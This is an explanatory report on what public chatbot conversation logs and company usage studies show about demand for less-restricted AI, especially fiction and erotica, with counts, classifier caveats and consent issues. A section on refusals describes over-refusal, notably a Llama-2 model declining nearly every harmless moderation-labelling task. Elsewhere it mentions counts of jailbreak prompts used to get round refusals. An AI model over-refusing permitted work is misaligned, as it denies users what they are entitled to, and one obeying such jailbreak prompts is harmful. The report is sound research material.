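# What real conversation logs reveal about demand for fewer restrictions on AI models

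## What are public conversation logs, and how can they show demand for fewer restrictions?

A conversation log is a record of what a user wrote to a chatbot and how it answered. The companies behind the big chatbots hold most of these logs and publish only summaries, but since 2023 several groups have collected real conversations in other ways and made them available to researchers.

Researchers can use the logs to find out what people want that chatbots will not give them. Providers train their models to decline some requests, including many for sexually explicit text and some about computer security or drugs. A refusal is an answer in which the model declines all or part of a request. Some users accept refusals, some argue, and some look for a model that refuses less. Anyone who writes the rules for a chatbot would want to know how large the demand for fewer restrictions is and what people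 want to do with the added freedom. The companies' own figures help little with sexual content. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) points out that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention it, despite wide press coverage of erotic chats.

### The main collections

Gupta and her co-authors consider WildChat arguably the best public collection. To build it, the Allen Institute for AI put two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, and in exchange for free access they let the institute collect and publish their chats. The first release contains 1,039,785 conversations.

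A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, followed, with newer GPT models and a public version that runs to 31 July 2025, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026). *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) puts the public version at 3.20 million conversations, after the removal of 1.54 million "toxic" ones. The removed conversations, about a third of the total and the part that matters most for a study of restrictions, are in a separate version that requires an access request. About 330,000 entries in the public version are duplicates, and 758,979 of the rest already appeared in the first release. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traces huge spikes in the later months to automated use, with the same prompt template sent repeatedly for jobs like translation, and excludes everything from September 2024 onwards.

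Even simple counts depend on the version of the dataset. Gupta and her co-authors count 573,453 English conversations in the first release, while *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts from 478,498. The difference is almost exactly the number of English conversations labeled toxic (94,870), so the smaller count probably excludes them.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents a million conversations from a website where visitors could talk to one model or compare two side by side. The site offered 25 models, some proprietary and some open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters. The team kept unsafe conversations in the release for safety research. Nearly half of the conversations are with a single open-weight model, Vicuna-13B, because it was the site's default, and 7,304 are with GPT-4. The dataset therefore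 mostly records how people used an open-weight model in the summer of 2023.

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M both come from research websites, which lack the features and hidden instructions of commercial chatbots. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses conversations from the commercial products themselves. Most chatbots let users publish a conversation as a web page with its own link. The researchers searched the Internet Archive for these links and copied the pages from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. ChatGPT supplied 72% of the conversations, and Claude supplied fewer than a thousand.

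An extension called *sharetrawl* adds links from code repositories, forums and social media, and its maintainers update it weekly. About 31% of its links come from ShareChat's list. It is by far the most current of these collections, with over 100,000 conversations from 2026.

| Collection | What answered | Period | Conversations | How users agreed | What the compilers took out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
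| WildChat, first release | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | April 2023 to April 2024 | about 1 million | Consent pop-ups | Personal data, by automatic tool | Allen Institute for AI |
| WildChat-4.8M, public version | GPT models | to July 2025 | 3,199,860 | Opt-in, in return for free access | 1.54 million toxic conversations | Yan and colleagues |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 25 models | April to August 2023 | 1,000,000 | Terms of use | Conversations with personal data, as far as found | Zheng and colleagues |
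| ShareChat | Five services | April 2023 to October 2025 | 142,808 | Made a public link; no research consent | Personal data, by automatic tool | Yan and colleagues |
| sharetrawl | Nine services | 2022 to September 2026 | 244,484 | Made a public link; no research consent | Child-safety material; anything a participant asks to withdraw | *sharetrawl* |

### Consent and privacy

WildChat's users saw two consent pop-ups. The second read, "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." That wording is unusually plain for online consent, but Gupta and colleagues still wonder how many people read or understood it. Users consented to LMSYS-Chat-1M through terms of use, which people read even less. The people in ShareChat and sharetrawl published their own conversations, but nobody asked them about including those conversations in a dataset. Yan's team worked under ethics approval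 and removed names, phone numbers and similar details. Sharetrawl's maintainers acknowledge that personal information remains. They approve access by hand, forbid attempts to identify anyone, and delete a conversation when a participant asks.

The best-known privacy problem concerns WildChat's early data. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial detector on samples that the institute had already cleaned once, and it still flagged personal information in over 70% of queries. Most of the hits were names of people and organisations, and many names in WildChat belong to fictional characters, so the figure may overstate how much real personal information the data contained. But the team also found a real passport number and many private access tokens for online services.

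They also found that almost 15% of queries touched a sensitive topic, such as sexual preferences or drug use, that a search for names and numbers will mostly miss. A detailed sexual fantasy can pass through the cleaning unchanged and still embarrass or endanger its author. The team notified WildChat's maintainers before publication. Gupta's group reports that the maintainers then took steps to remove the additional data, and considers the remaining risk small enough to justify research, though not zero.

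### What a moderation flag means

Researchers often find sensitive conversations in logs too large to read in full by using moderation flags, which are labels an automatic classifier sets after scoring text for sexual content, violence, hate and similar categories. Zheng's team ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on every message in LMSYS-Chat-1M and counted a conversation as unsafe if any message in it was flagged. They found 54,427 such conversations, about 5% of the total, and 33,968 of these had a flag for sexual content.

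Other compilers use different criteria. The WildChat team labeled a conversation toxic if either OpenAI's service or Detoxify, an open-source classifier, flagged even one turn. The team counted a Detoxify score above 0.1 as toxic, while sharetrawl's cut-off is 0.5. The share of turns flagged also depends on the classifier. In sharetrawl, Detoxify flagged 1.69% of about two million turns, and Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, flagged 4.80%.

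Datasets with similar shares of flagged conversations can also differ greatly in what was flagged. In *sharetrawl*, a large language model judged whole conversations and flagged 6.15% of them, close to the 5% flagged in LMSYS-Chat-1M. But 12,564 of the 14,998 flagged conversations in *sharetrawl* were labeled for misinformation, a category that does not appear among the LMSYS flags, and only 1,921 were labeled for sexual content.

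Classifiers also miss messages they should flag. Zheng and colleagues built a small test, mostly from toxic messages that one version of OpenAI's classifier had failed to flag. The next version scored 0.36 out of 1 on it, and GPT-4 scored 0.71. The newer version still missed some ordinary requests for erotic stories. The number of flagged messages is therefore a poor measure of how many explicit requests (requests for erotic or sexually graphic text) the logs contain.

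A flag on a user's message also does not show that the model refused, and a flag on the model's answer usually suggests that it complied. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 831 conversations with Llama-2-13B-chat, a heavily safety-trained model from Meta, contain a flagged user message, but only 53 contain a flagged answer. For Vicuna-33B, which had little safety training, the figures are 7,083 and 6,721.

The classifier's label does not show harm either, because the classifier scores words. A murder in a thriller and a threat against a neighbour can get the same label, and the score does not reflect what the user did with the answer.

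### Policy refusals, capability refusals and over-refusals

Finding refusals in the logs requires classifying the answers. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of how refusals affect users' willingness to continue, used a small OpenAI model for this, with an open classifier called WildGuard as a fallback. The two agreed on 89% of the answers both labelled, so roughly one in nine of those answers is open to dispute. Kireyev is particularly concerned about errors in classifying soft or partial refusals.

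Models also decline requests for different reasons. A policy refusal means that the request is not allowed, while a capability refusal means that the model cannot do what the user wants, as when someone asks a chatbot without web access for today's train times. Looser rules would not fix a capability refusal, so only policy refusals are relevant to demand for fewer restrictions. Kireyev's definition covers safety, policy and capability refusals together. His analysis keeps only prompts with at least a slight moderation risk, which probably excludes most capability refusals, but a count over a whole log would include them. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* reports that WildChat conversations that ended in an immediate refusal generally did so because the input was invalid. A search for apologetic phrases would pick up many of these.

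Over-refusal is when a model declines a request that its provider's own rules would allow. To the user, it looks the same as a correct policy refusal. Telling them apart requires the provider's rules at the time, which the logs do not include. Sometimes the case is fairly clear anyway. Zheng's team asked Llama-2-7B-chat to sort messages into moderation categories, a task meant to catch harmful text, and the model refused nearly every time. The team attributed this to excessive caution.

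Chance also plays a part, because chatbots usually pick their words with some randomness and can answer the same prompt differently. Kireyev found two conversations in which users sent Vicuna-13B an identical request for a somewhat violent gangster's speech. The model refused one user and wrote the speech for the other, so one of the two answers was wrong, whatever the right rule was.

Providers can reduce over-refusals through better training, without changing their rules. A user who runs into a correct policy refusal wants the rules to be different, so counting both kinds of refusal together will overstate how many people want different rules.

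### Four signs of demand

Four events can count as evidence that someone wants fewer restrictions. From weakest to strongest:

1. The user asks for restricted content.
2. The model refuses.
3. The user tries again.
4. The user moves to a less-restricted model, one that refuses fewer kinds of request than the main commercial chatbots do.

All the collections contain requests for restricted content, though the public version of WildChat-4.8M omits most of them. These requests are weak evidence of demand for fewer restrictions because asking takes little effort. Some people are only testing the model, and if it complies, no restriction blocked the request.

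A refusal in a conversation log shows that a real user's request ran into a model's restrictions. How often this happens depends as much on the model as on what people ask. Among LMSYS prompts with some moderation risk, Llama-2-13B-chat refused 68% and Vicuna-13B refused about 24%. LMSYS-Chat-1M and the restricted version of WildChat-4.8M are the best places to look for refusals. Shared links can provide examples, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often refusals occur, because people post conversations they find funny or outrageous, which may include silly refusals.

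Retrying a refused request takes effort, so it is better evidence that the user cared about the request than a single attempt is. Any log with several turns can show retries within a conversation, but finding them across conversations requires some way to recognise the user. WildChat includes scrambled IP addresses, which identify users only roughly because people share connections and switch between them. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifier, so someone who pastes the same request into a new chat looks like a different user.

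Retrying is also narrower than re-engagement, which means only that the user sends another message after the model's answer. That message might be a rephrased request, a complaint or a change of subject, so someone has to read it to find out which. When the user sends nothing more, the reason is even harder to determine, because they may have lost interest or opened another chatbot. Kireyev says his method measures drop-off within a conversation and cannot detect whether anyone left the service.

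Moving to a less-restricted model would be the strongest sign of demand, because the user gives up a familiar product and makes the effort to find another. No ordinary log records a person's move from one service to another. The closest substitute is LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website where visitors could choose among many models. About 23% of conversations with the permissive Vicuna-33B contain a flagged user message, against 5% for GPT-4 and 3% for Claude 2. People with restricted requests may have drifted towards a model that answered them, but a few heavy users with copied prompts could also have produced this difference. Without user identifiers, there is no way to check.

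Some people may have switched services before the log began. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that some WildChat users came there to avoid a ban from OpenAI. Records from roleplay services and other less-restricted models also leave out any requests that another chatbot refused before users arrived.

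## How well do the logs represent chatbot users?

None of the public collections is a random sample of chatbot users. Each service attracted particular kinds of users, and the compilers then removed some of what they collected. Some of these distortions make demand for fewer restrictions look larger than it is, and others make it look smaller.

### Who used each service

In the paper that introduced the WildChat dataset, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) think most users probably had some connection to IT, because the chatbots were hosted on Hugging Face. People also posted the link on several Reddit forums, which may have brought in many users from a few communities.

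For a study of restrictions, anonymity probably matters more. Users did not have to register, so they could ask for things they would not type into an account with their name on it, and Zhao's team expects more toxic content for that reason. Gupta and colleagues suggest other reasons for choosing WildChat. It was free, it did not have the usual limits on use, and it may have attracted people in countries that ban ChatGPT. Russia and China account for about a quarter of the users' IP addresses. Someone who used WildChat only because they could not open a ChatGPT account was not there to avoid refusals.

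Zhao's team ran the same OpenAI classifier over several datasets, which allows a rough comparison. It flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat and 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, although the second figure is based on a sample of only 1,000 and could easily be off by a percentage point. Sexual content accounted for nearly nine in ten of WildChat's flagged user turns. WildChat probably overstates how often people in general make explicit requests.

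LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, which invited visitors to test models and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Gupta and colleagues think this game-like setting changes what people type. A visitor may ask for something forbidden just to see which model complies, and the log would look the same if they had wanted the text. Its user messages average about 70 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 296 in WildChat. That difference is consistent with quick tests, though some very long messages raise WildChat's average. The criticism applies less to conversations with a single model, which involved no vote.

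Shared links probably have the opposite bias, because few people publish a conversation that would embarrass them. In ShareGPT, an older collection of shared ChatGPT conversations, the OpenAI classifier flagged 0.16% of user turns, less than a thirtieth of WildChat's rate. Shared conversations also tend to be long. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* finds that users replied to an average of 6.9 answers per conversation in its ShareChat sample and 3.3 in its WildChat sample. A conversation that ended when the first request was refused is unlikely to appear in ShareChat.

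The logs also age quickly. In April and May 2023, the classifiers flagged a larger share of WildChat's answers than of its user messages. The share of flagged answers then dropped sharply, which Zhao's team attributes mainly to an update that OpenAI released on 27 June. Refusal rates measured that spring would have been outdated by July. The newest conversations in the public WildChat-4.8M are now more than a year old.

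### Counting conversations or counting users

A few very active people can dominate a log. Gupta and colleagues classified 34% of the English conversations in WildChat's first release as fiction. When they kept only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%. The most active 2% of fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations.

A made-up example shows how the two figures can differ so much. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users. Of these, 98 hold one conversation each, and 5 of those conversations are fiction. The other 2 users hold 25 conversations each, all fiction. Fiction then makes up 55 of the 148 conversations, or 37%, but only 7% of users wrote any.

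The conversation share shows how often the model will get requests for fiction, and so how much of its output a rule change would affect, while the user share shows how many people the change would affect. If the provider in the example banned fiction, it would turn away more than a third of its traffic but only 7% of its users. WildChat's 34% is a share of conversations, so it doesn't show that a third of users want fiction.

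The share of users who asked for fiction at least once must be even higher than 7.1%. In the example, everyone writes either nothing but fiction or none at all, while real people mix their requests. If Gupta's team picked each person's conversation at random, someone with one story among ten conversations had a one-in-ten chance of being counted as a fiction user.

Gupta and colleagues merged IP addresses from the same state when very similar prompts came from them, so that a person using several addresses would be counted once. This works for someone who writes at home and in a library, but it can also merge different people who copied the same prompt from the web. Merging reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users. All of WildChat has more than 200,000 addresses, so these are presumably just the fiction users. If so, the top 2% are about 200 people, and they produced over 156,000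 conversations, more than a quarter of the release's English conversations.

Heavy users also affect the data on restricted content. Zhao's team counted copies of seven well-known prompts that people paste into a chat to get round refusals. The most common, written for explicit stories, appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. A more general prompt appears less often, 2,337 times, but came from more users, 531.

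### WildChat compared with Bing Copilot

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compares WildChat with a mainstream product, Microsoft's Bing Copilot. It uses logs from about 12,000 Copilot users from April to September 2024, who were active on anywhere from one day to 50 or more. A language model assigned each conversation a subject, and the researchers compared Copilot's mix of subjects with that of WildChat-4.8M, using only data from before September 2024.

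They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence between WildChat's mix of subjects and Copilot's was 0.28 for the least active Copilot users and 0.19 for the most active. WildChat users as a group therefore resemble Copilot's most active users more than its least active ones, though not very closely.

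WildChat and Copilot differ most in creative writing. Among people active on ten days or fewer, it made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations and 3.5% of Copilot conversations. Programming was also more common in WildChat (14.5% against 5.1%). But the "adult" category, which covers pornographic content, was slightly smaller in WildChat, at 0.4% against 0.6%.

The last pair of figures is only weak evidence that WildChat does not overstate interest in sexual content. Hicke and Tomlinson used the public version of WildChat-4.8M, which lacks the flagged conversations. Each conversation was also assigned only one subject, so an erotic story could count as creative writing. And Copilot was part of a search engine, so some people in its adult category were probably looking for websites.

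The 21.6% for creative writing also seems hard to reconcile with the 7.1% for fiction in the recount by user. The figures differ partly because Hicke and Tomlinson group users by the number of days they were active. They kept addresses with up to 161 conversations, so someone who wrote 100 stories in a week belongs to the least active group. A heavy user whose address kept changing would look like several light users. Hicke and Tomlinson's creative writing category also includes poems, songs and editing, in all languages.

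Copilot's logs are skewed too. At the start of the study period, 62% of its tasks were simple factual lookups, as one would expect of a search product, so the logs probably understate how much creative writing people do with chatbots in general.

### Removed and repeated conversations in WildChat-4.8M

The public version of WildChat-4.8M omits the 1.54 million conversations labeled toxic. One flagged request was enough to exclude a whole conversation, even if the model had refused it. The public version therefore understates how many explicit requests users made and how many the model refused. Most of the explicit requests that remain are ones the classifiers missed, so they are not typical of those removed.

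Removing conversations labeled toxic also removes some ordinary fiction. In the first release, 35% of English fiction conversations have a toxic label, compared with 17% of all English conversations. Dropping every labeled conversation would reduce fiction's share from 34% to about 27%. A researcher who used only the public files would see less fiction, and probably tamer fiction, than people asked for.

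The toxic label also covers more of the newer data, rising from about 19% of the first release to 32% of WildChat-4.8M. People may have asked for restricted content more often over time, or an automated program may have sent the same flagged text thousands of times. Only researchers with access to the full version can check these explanations.

Automated traffic is a problem in the public version. Hicke and Tomlinson called a conversation "templated" if at least 100 conversations began with the same 500 characters. They found 774 of these shared openings, which account for 39% of the dataset. The most common one appears 200,698 times and instructs the model to act as a named, playful chatbot in the group chat of an online game. A search for roleplay could count these as 200,000 requests, or 6% of all conversations, even though one person's program may have sent them all.

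*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* applies a much broader filter. It starts with the 1,016,665 English conversations that remain after removing exact duplicates and everything already in the first release. It then drops any conversation whose opening message contains a seven-word sequence that appears more than 100 times in the collection. This removes 76% of the new English conversations, leaving 247,830. In the first release, the same filter removes 36%.

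The 76% figure overestimates automated traffic. A stock opening such as "I want you to act as a" is seven words long, and thousands of people may have typed it independently, so the filter would remove many genuine roleplay requests. It would also remove anyone who really did ask for the same story more than 100 times. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge that their definition has the opposite weakness, because it misses templates that vary near the beginning. For most questions about demand, the first release is the safer choice, despite its age.

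### What the companies' own reports add

The companies have data from far more users than any public log does. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT, which about 10% of the world's adults had adopted by July 2025. They found that self-expression made up a relatively small share of use. Only 0.4% of the study's messages involved games or roleplay, and 1.9% involved relationships and personal reflection, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*.

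These shares depend heavily on how the researchers drew the categories. A request for an erotic story could be counted under writing, one of the three largest topics, instead of in the 0.4%. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, also sorts usage by purpose and puts 11% under "Expressing", which usually means personal reflection, exploration or play.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) starts from about 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%, which would be fewer than 4,500 conversations in the whole sample.

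Anthropic says the 0.1% reflects Claude's training to discourage such roleplay, and its usage policy prohibits sexually explicit content. The method lowers the figure further. The researchers excluded conversations that mainly produced content, including non-interactive stories, and roleplay conversations with fewer than four user messages. If Claude refused the opening request and the user gave up, the conversation did not count. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how many people wanted this roleplay, because it includes only what got under way on a service that tries to prevent it.

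Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any category it analysed, and concludes that heavy users do not drive the results. This rules out a small group like the one behind WildChat's fiction, but the percentages are still shares of conversations, not of users. In a random sample of conversations, someone who chats ten times as often is ten times as likely to appear. If the 100-user example above had a million times as many users with the same habits, a small random sample of their conversations would almost never include the same person twice, but about 37% of it would still be fiction.

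| Source | What the figure counts | Share | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Explicit requests in WildChat's first release | 10% of conversations | Languages other than English |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | Pornographic content on Bing Copilot, less active users | 0.6% of conversations | Erotica classified as creative writing |
| United Nations University | Games and roleplay on ChatGPT | 0.4% of messages | Stories classified as writing |
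| Anthropic | Romantic or sexual roleplay on Claude | Under 0.1% of conversations | Non-interactive stories; roleplay with fewer than four user messages |

Newer reports use even larger samples but also leave out some of the people who matter most for measuring demand for fewer restrictions. OpenAI now publishes usage statistics through the third quarter of 2026, broken down by region, user group and topic. OpenAI's *Data download* describes a dataset of 1.8 million conversations from July 2024 to December 2025. The dataset excludes deleted conversations, users who opted out of model training, users who gave an age under 18, and users whose accounts OpenAI had deactivated or banned. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, which follows new accounts up to May 2026, also leaves out banned users and minors.

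Privacy is one of the good reasons for these exclusions. But people probably delete embarrassing conversations more often than other conversations, and when a user loses an account over prohibited requests, all of those requests are missing from the data. Some of the same people may appear in WildChat, if Mireshghallah's group is right that users went there to avoid a ban.

A more recent Anthropic study focuses on advice. Users asked for personal advice in about 6% of a million Claude conversations, most often about health or careers, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?*

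Gupta and colleagues are suspicious of the companies' silence about erotica. They concede that the companies may have counted it under a broad category such as content creation, but think the companies have little financial reason to be open about it. The criticism is fair for the general usage reports, although Anthropic did report a figure for romantic and sexual roleplay.

The companies' samples are far broader than WildChat's. They cover ordinary users of the products themselves, while WildChat covers people who found a free research page. The company data are clearly better for describing what a typical ChatGPT user does, and WildChat's figure of 10% for explicit requests is not a reliable estimate for ChatGPT as a whole.

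Games and roleplay make up only 0.4% of messages, but at 2.5 billion messages a day, that is 10 million daily, nearly four times the 2.6 million turns that WildChat's first release collected in over a year. Even better sampling would miss requests that people never made. Someone who knows that ChatGPT or Claude will refuse to write an explicit story may not bother to ask, and will then count as a user with no interest in one.

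## How much of what people ask for is fiction or sexual content?

Gupta and colleagues found that more than a third of the English conversations in WildChat's first release contain a request for fiction (only 7.1% when each user counts once), and about a tenth contain a request for sexually explicit content. These requests overlap heavily because people who wanted sexual content mostly asked for it as a story.

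### How Gupta's team counted

The team first searched users' prompts for the words "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene", and found matches in 200,334 conversations, or 35% of the 573,453 in English. But "script" also appears in programming questions, and many requests for fiction use none of the four words.

For the main count, OpenAI's o4-mini model used the first three exchanges of each conversation to classify whether the user had asked for fiction, fanfiction (stories that borrow characters or settings from existing works) or sexually explicit content. It labeled 195,271 conversations, or 34%, as fiction. The keyword search produced nearly the same total, but the two methods agreed on only about half of the conversations, so its total was close partly by luck.

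The definition of fiction was broad and covered anything "imaginative, speculative, or not grounded in real-world facts", including roleplay. The example in the model's instructions was a question about how a *Game of Thrones* character's story would change if she were a lady. Many of the 195,271 conversations are therefore not requests for a story in the ordinary sense.

The explicit label depends on what the user wanted. The instructions told the model to include heavy innuendo and conversations in which the chatbot did not go along with the request. Because refused requests still count, the label measures demand better than a moderation flag does, but it does not show how many users got what they asked for.

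The model labeled 57,724 conversations, or 10%, as explicit. Of these, 52,231 (about 90%) are also fiction. Of the fiction, 27% is explicit, compared with about 1.5% of the English conversations that are not fiction.

The 90% figure is probably too high. Before the model read any conversations, the team used a list of words to filter out those unlikely to be fiction. The list includes "translate the following" and the names of two image generators, "Stable Diffusion" and "Midjourney". The filter could therefore remove requests to translate an erotic passage or help describe an explicit picture before the model could label them explicit.

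The label also combines erotica about adults with sexual material involving minors, which would stay prohibited even under looser rules, so the 10% doesn't measure the share of conversations those rules could serve.

### How far off the explicit count could be

To check the model, the three authors labeled 300 randomly chosen conversations by hand. Of the conversations the model labeled explicit, 84% really were (its precision), and it found 69% of all the explicit conversations (its recall).

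These two numbers allow a rough correction. If 84% of the 57,724 labels are right, the model found about 48,500 explicit conversations. If those are 69% of all the explicit conversations, the total is about 70,000, or 12% of the English conversations instead of 10%. The same correction raises the figure for fiction only from 34% to 35%, because the model was much better at recognising it (precision 0.97, recall 0.94).

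The 12% estimate is rough because it relies on a small sample of 300 conversations. If about one in eight is explicit, the sample contained fewer than 40 explicit conversations, and recall was measured only on those. The true recall could be between about 0.53 and 0.82, given the usual margin of error for a sample that small. The corrected share would then be between 10% and 16%, without accounting for error in the precision.

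Some heavy users sent almost the same prompt thousands of times, so if the model misclassifies one of those prompts, it probably repeats the error thousands of times. A sample of 300 could easily miss this. The authors' agreement with each other was 0.80 for explicit content and 0.90 for fiction, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

The model probably undercounted, as Gupta and her co-authors point out. It also saw only the first three exchanges, so it could not detect a conversation that turned sexual later.

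### Why other counts differ

Zhao and colleagues measured sexual content in the same release with OpenAI's moderation classifier and got a lower figure. Their results table lists 5.93 for sexual content, 0.79 for violence, 0.70 for harassment, 0.14 for hate and 0.05 for self-harm, without giving a unit. These are plausibly percentages of turns, but elsewhere the paper reports that the classifier flagged 6.05% of user turns and that 88.51% of those were sexual, which works out to 5.4%, not 5.93%. Perhaps the table counts an exchange if either the user's message or the answer was flagged. A second classifier, Detoxify, gives 4.81 for sexually explicit text. On any of these readings, sexual content makes up roughly 5% or 6% of turns, and OpenAI's classifier flagged it about seven times as often as violence.

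That is about half of the 10% that Gupta's team found. The moderation figures cover all languages, and they count turns. If a ten-turn conversation contains one explicit request, only a tenth of its turns are explicit, but a count by conversation treats the whole conversation as explicit. The classifier also misses some requests for erotic stories.

Sexual content is less common in LMSYS-Chat-1M than in WildChat. Zheng and colleagues found a sexual flag on 33,968 conversations, 3.4% of the total. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) found one on 2.58% of user turns in the 777,453 English conversations, about half of WildChat's rate. They also used their own word list to find abuse and attempts to override a model's rules. Of the turns caught by either the moderation flags or the word list, 37% exactly repeated an earlier one.

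Zheng's team also sorted prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 groups by similarity. Five groups concerned coding and software, and the team described three others as unsafe. The groups differ in size, so this doesn't mean that 15% of prompts were unsafe. The team dropped prompts longer than 1,536 characters, around 270 words, which would remove many detailed story requests.

In 2024, Jeremy Merrill and Rachel Lerman of The Washington Post read a random sample of 458 WildChat queries. According to *What do people really ask chatbots?*, by the programmer Simon Willison, they classed 21% as creative writing and roleplay, 18% as homework help and 7% as coding. Vice's *People Mostly Use AI for Homework Help and Erotic Fiction* reports that about 7% of conversations were attempts to get sexual content. If that figure comes from the sample of 458, it is based on about 32 conversations,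 and the true share could be anything from 5% to 10%, which is compatible with Gupta's 10%.

The 21% for creative writing is too far below 34% to be due to chance. The reporters may have defined the category more narrowly, and they probably worked with different data. According to Vice, the analysis covered nearly 200,000 English conversations, about a third of the number in the first release.

Broad definitions can also raise the figure. Zhao's team ran a classifier on 1,000 conversations and put 61.9% of the English ones under "assisting or creative writing". That category presumably includes a lot of help with ordinary writing, such as emails and essays, so the figure is weak evidence of how much people ask for fiction.

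*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) uses the full WildChat-4.8M, including the conversations that the public version leaves out. The researchers kept English prompts of at least 20 words, about 2.56 million, and used a language model to label requests for stories. It labeled 275,635 prompts, or 10.8%, as story requests. In a check of 100 prompts, about a fifth of those labeled as story requests were not, so the real share may be nearer 8%.

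Interest in fiction did not necessarily fall by two thirds after the first release, because Deshmukh's team told its model to leave out roleplay and character descriptions, and counted single prompts. The later data also contain a lot of automated traffic, which lowers the share of everything else.

In the same study, 43.5% of story prompts were explicit, compared with 8.5% of all prompts. Its definition of explicit is wider than Gupta's, since it includes crude humour about the body and fetish content without any sexual language. Stories account for about 55% of explicit prompts by these figures, well below the 90% in Gupta's data. Much of the gap probably comes from roleplay, which only one of the studies counts as fiction.

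WildChat's toxic label is missing from about a quarter of the explicit prompts in Deshmukh's data, and 28.5% of the story prompts without the label are explicit. The public version of WildChat-4.8M therefore still contains a good deal of erotica.

| Source | Data | What the figure counts | Sexual or explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | WildChat, first release, English | Conversations with an explicit request, refused or not | 10%, or about 12% after correction |
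| Deshmukh and colleagues | WildChat-4.8M, full version, English | Prompts of 20 words or more; includes fetish content and body humour | 8.5% |
| Vice, on the Post's analysis | WildChat, English | Conversations seeking sexual content | 7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | WildChat, first release, all languages | Turns with a sexual flag | 5% to 6% |
| Zheng and colleagues | LMSYS-Chat-1M, all languages | Conversations with a sexual flag on any message | 3.4% |
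| Zeng and colleagues | LMSYS-Chat-1M, English | User turns with a sexual flag | 2.6% |

For demand in WildChat, Gupta's figure is the best of these, because it counts requests and includes the ones that the chatbot turned down.

### What the story requests are like

Real requests for fiction are much longer than the one-line prompts people often use to test chatbots, such as a request for a poem about family. The median opening prompt in Gupta's fiction conversations has 103 words, and a quarter of the story prompts in Deshmukh's collection have more than 309. The stories chatbots write are short. WildChat's answers average 385 words, while a typical piece of Harry Potter fanfiction has about 20,000.

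One user's 182-word prompt illustrates the genre. It describes a news editor who wants to undo her parents' forced marriage and a journalist who wants to solve a murder. A car takes them back to 1994, they fall in love, and the journalist learns that his father was the killer. The user names the heroine's school and specifies that she buys a scarf, but leaves the dialogue entirely to the model. GPT-3.5 used nearly every detail and wrote a melodramatic time-travel story full of stock phrases. Gupta and her co-authors think this is more or less what the user wanted.

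The same user asked for dozens of versions over a couple of weeks. In some, the scarf is magical, and in one follow-up the couple have a son. Over eleven months, this user had more than 900 conversations, over 200 of which involved the actor Matthew Broderick. Gupta's team calls such users "story cyclers" because they work on one story for a while, move to another and often come back.

Others stay with a single story. The most active fiction user in WildChat started almost the same scene thousands of times over several months, with characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!*. They appear in 11.5% of all fiction conversations, but the game ranks far lower when each user counts once, so a developer who relied on the raw log would badly overestimate its popularity.

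Repetition is common among less extreme users too. Among people with at least two fiction conversations, an average of 42% of each person's opening prompts were repeats or near-repeats. For the ten most active users the figure was 85%, or about 15 distinct openings per 100 conversations.

A repeated prompt may mean that the user was unhappy with the answer, or that they enjoyed it and wanted another version. Gupta and colleagues think enjoyment is the likelier explanation in many cases, but they also see signs that people retry until they get something they like. The *Doki Doki* user often restarted with the same prompt and later pasted part of an answer into a longer prompt. This matters for a study of restrictions because someone who sends a prompt ten times is not necessarily trying to get past a refusal.

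To study these revisions more closely, Deshmukh and colleagues grouped prompts whose openings shared many three-word sequences, then linked each prompt to the most similar earlier one. This produced a tree for each story, with a branch wherever the user went back and tried something else. Of the 24,291 trees, the median has three prompts and the largest has 1,811. In 94% of cases, the earlier version was in a different conversation, so a researcher who reads conversations one at a time will miss most of this activity.

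About 40% of the edits changed the plot, and another 14% changed a character's looks, personality or abilities. The edits had little effect on how distinctive the stories were, as the vocabulary became only slightly more unusual compared with other people's stories between the first version and the last.

Most people did far less. The story prompts came from 14,404 IP addresses, with a median of two prompts each.

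### Violent and dark stories

People also ask for murder, cruelty and abuse in their fiction, but neither Gupta's team nor Deshmukh's labeled stories for violence. In one of Gupta's examples, a user asked for a scene in which two heroes of the video game *Persona 4* turn out to be a sadistic manipulator and a violent brute who adore each other. GPT-4 wrote it as a screenplay.

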